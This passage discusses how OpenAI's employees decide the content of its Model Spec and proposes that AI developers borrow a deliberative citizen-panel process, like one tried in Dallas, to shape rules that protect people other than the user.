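As of March 2026, OpenAI's staff still decided what went into its Model Spec. OpenAI said then that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group of employees approves the final version. It treats public feedback as one source of ideas among several, and says it is still investing in collective alignment. By Anderson's standards, this is closer to a company listening carefully to its customers than to citizens making a decision together.

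A developer that wanted to go further could borrow from the experiment in Dallas. It could choose participants by lot, tell them which risks worried its staff, and let them question the staff and one another. They could then comment on the wording of a rule, and the company could publish its reasons whenever it refused a change. This would cost more than a survey and couldn't cover every rule, so the company might reserve the process for limits that protect people other than the user. The minority family would need a place in the discussion even if none of its members had ever used the assistant.
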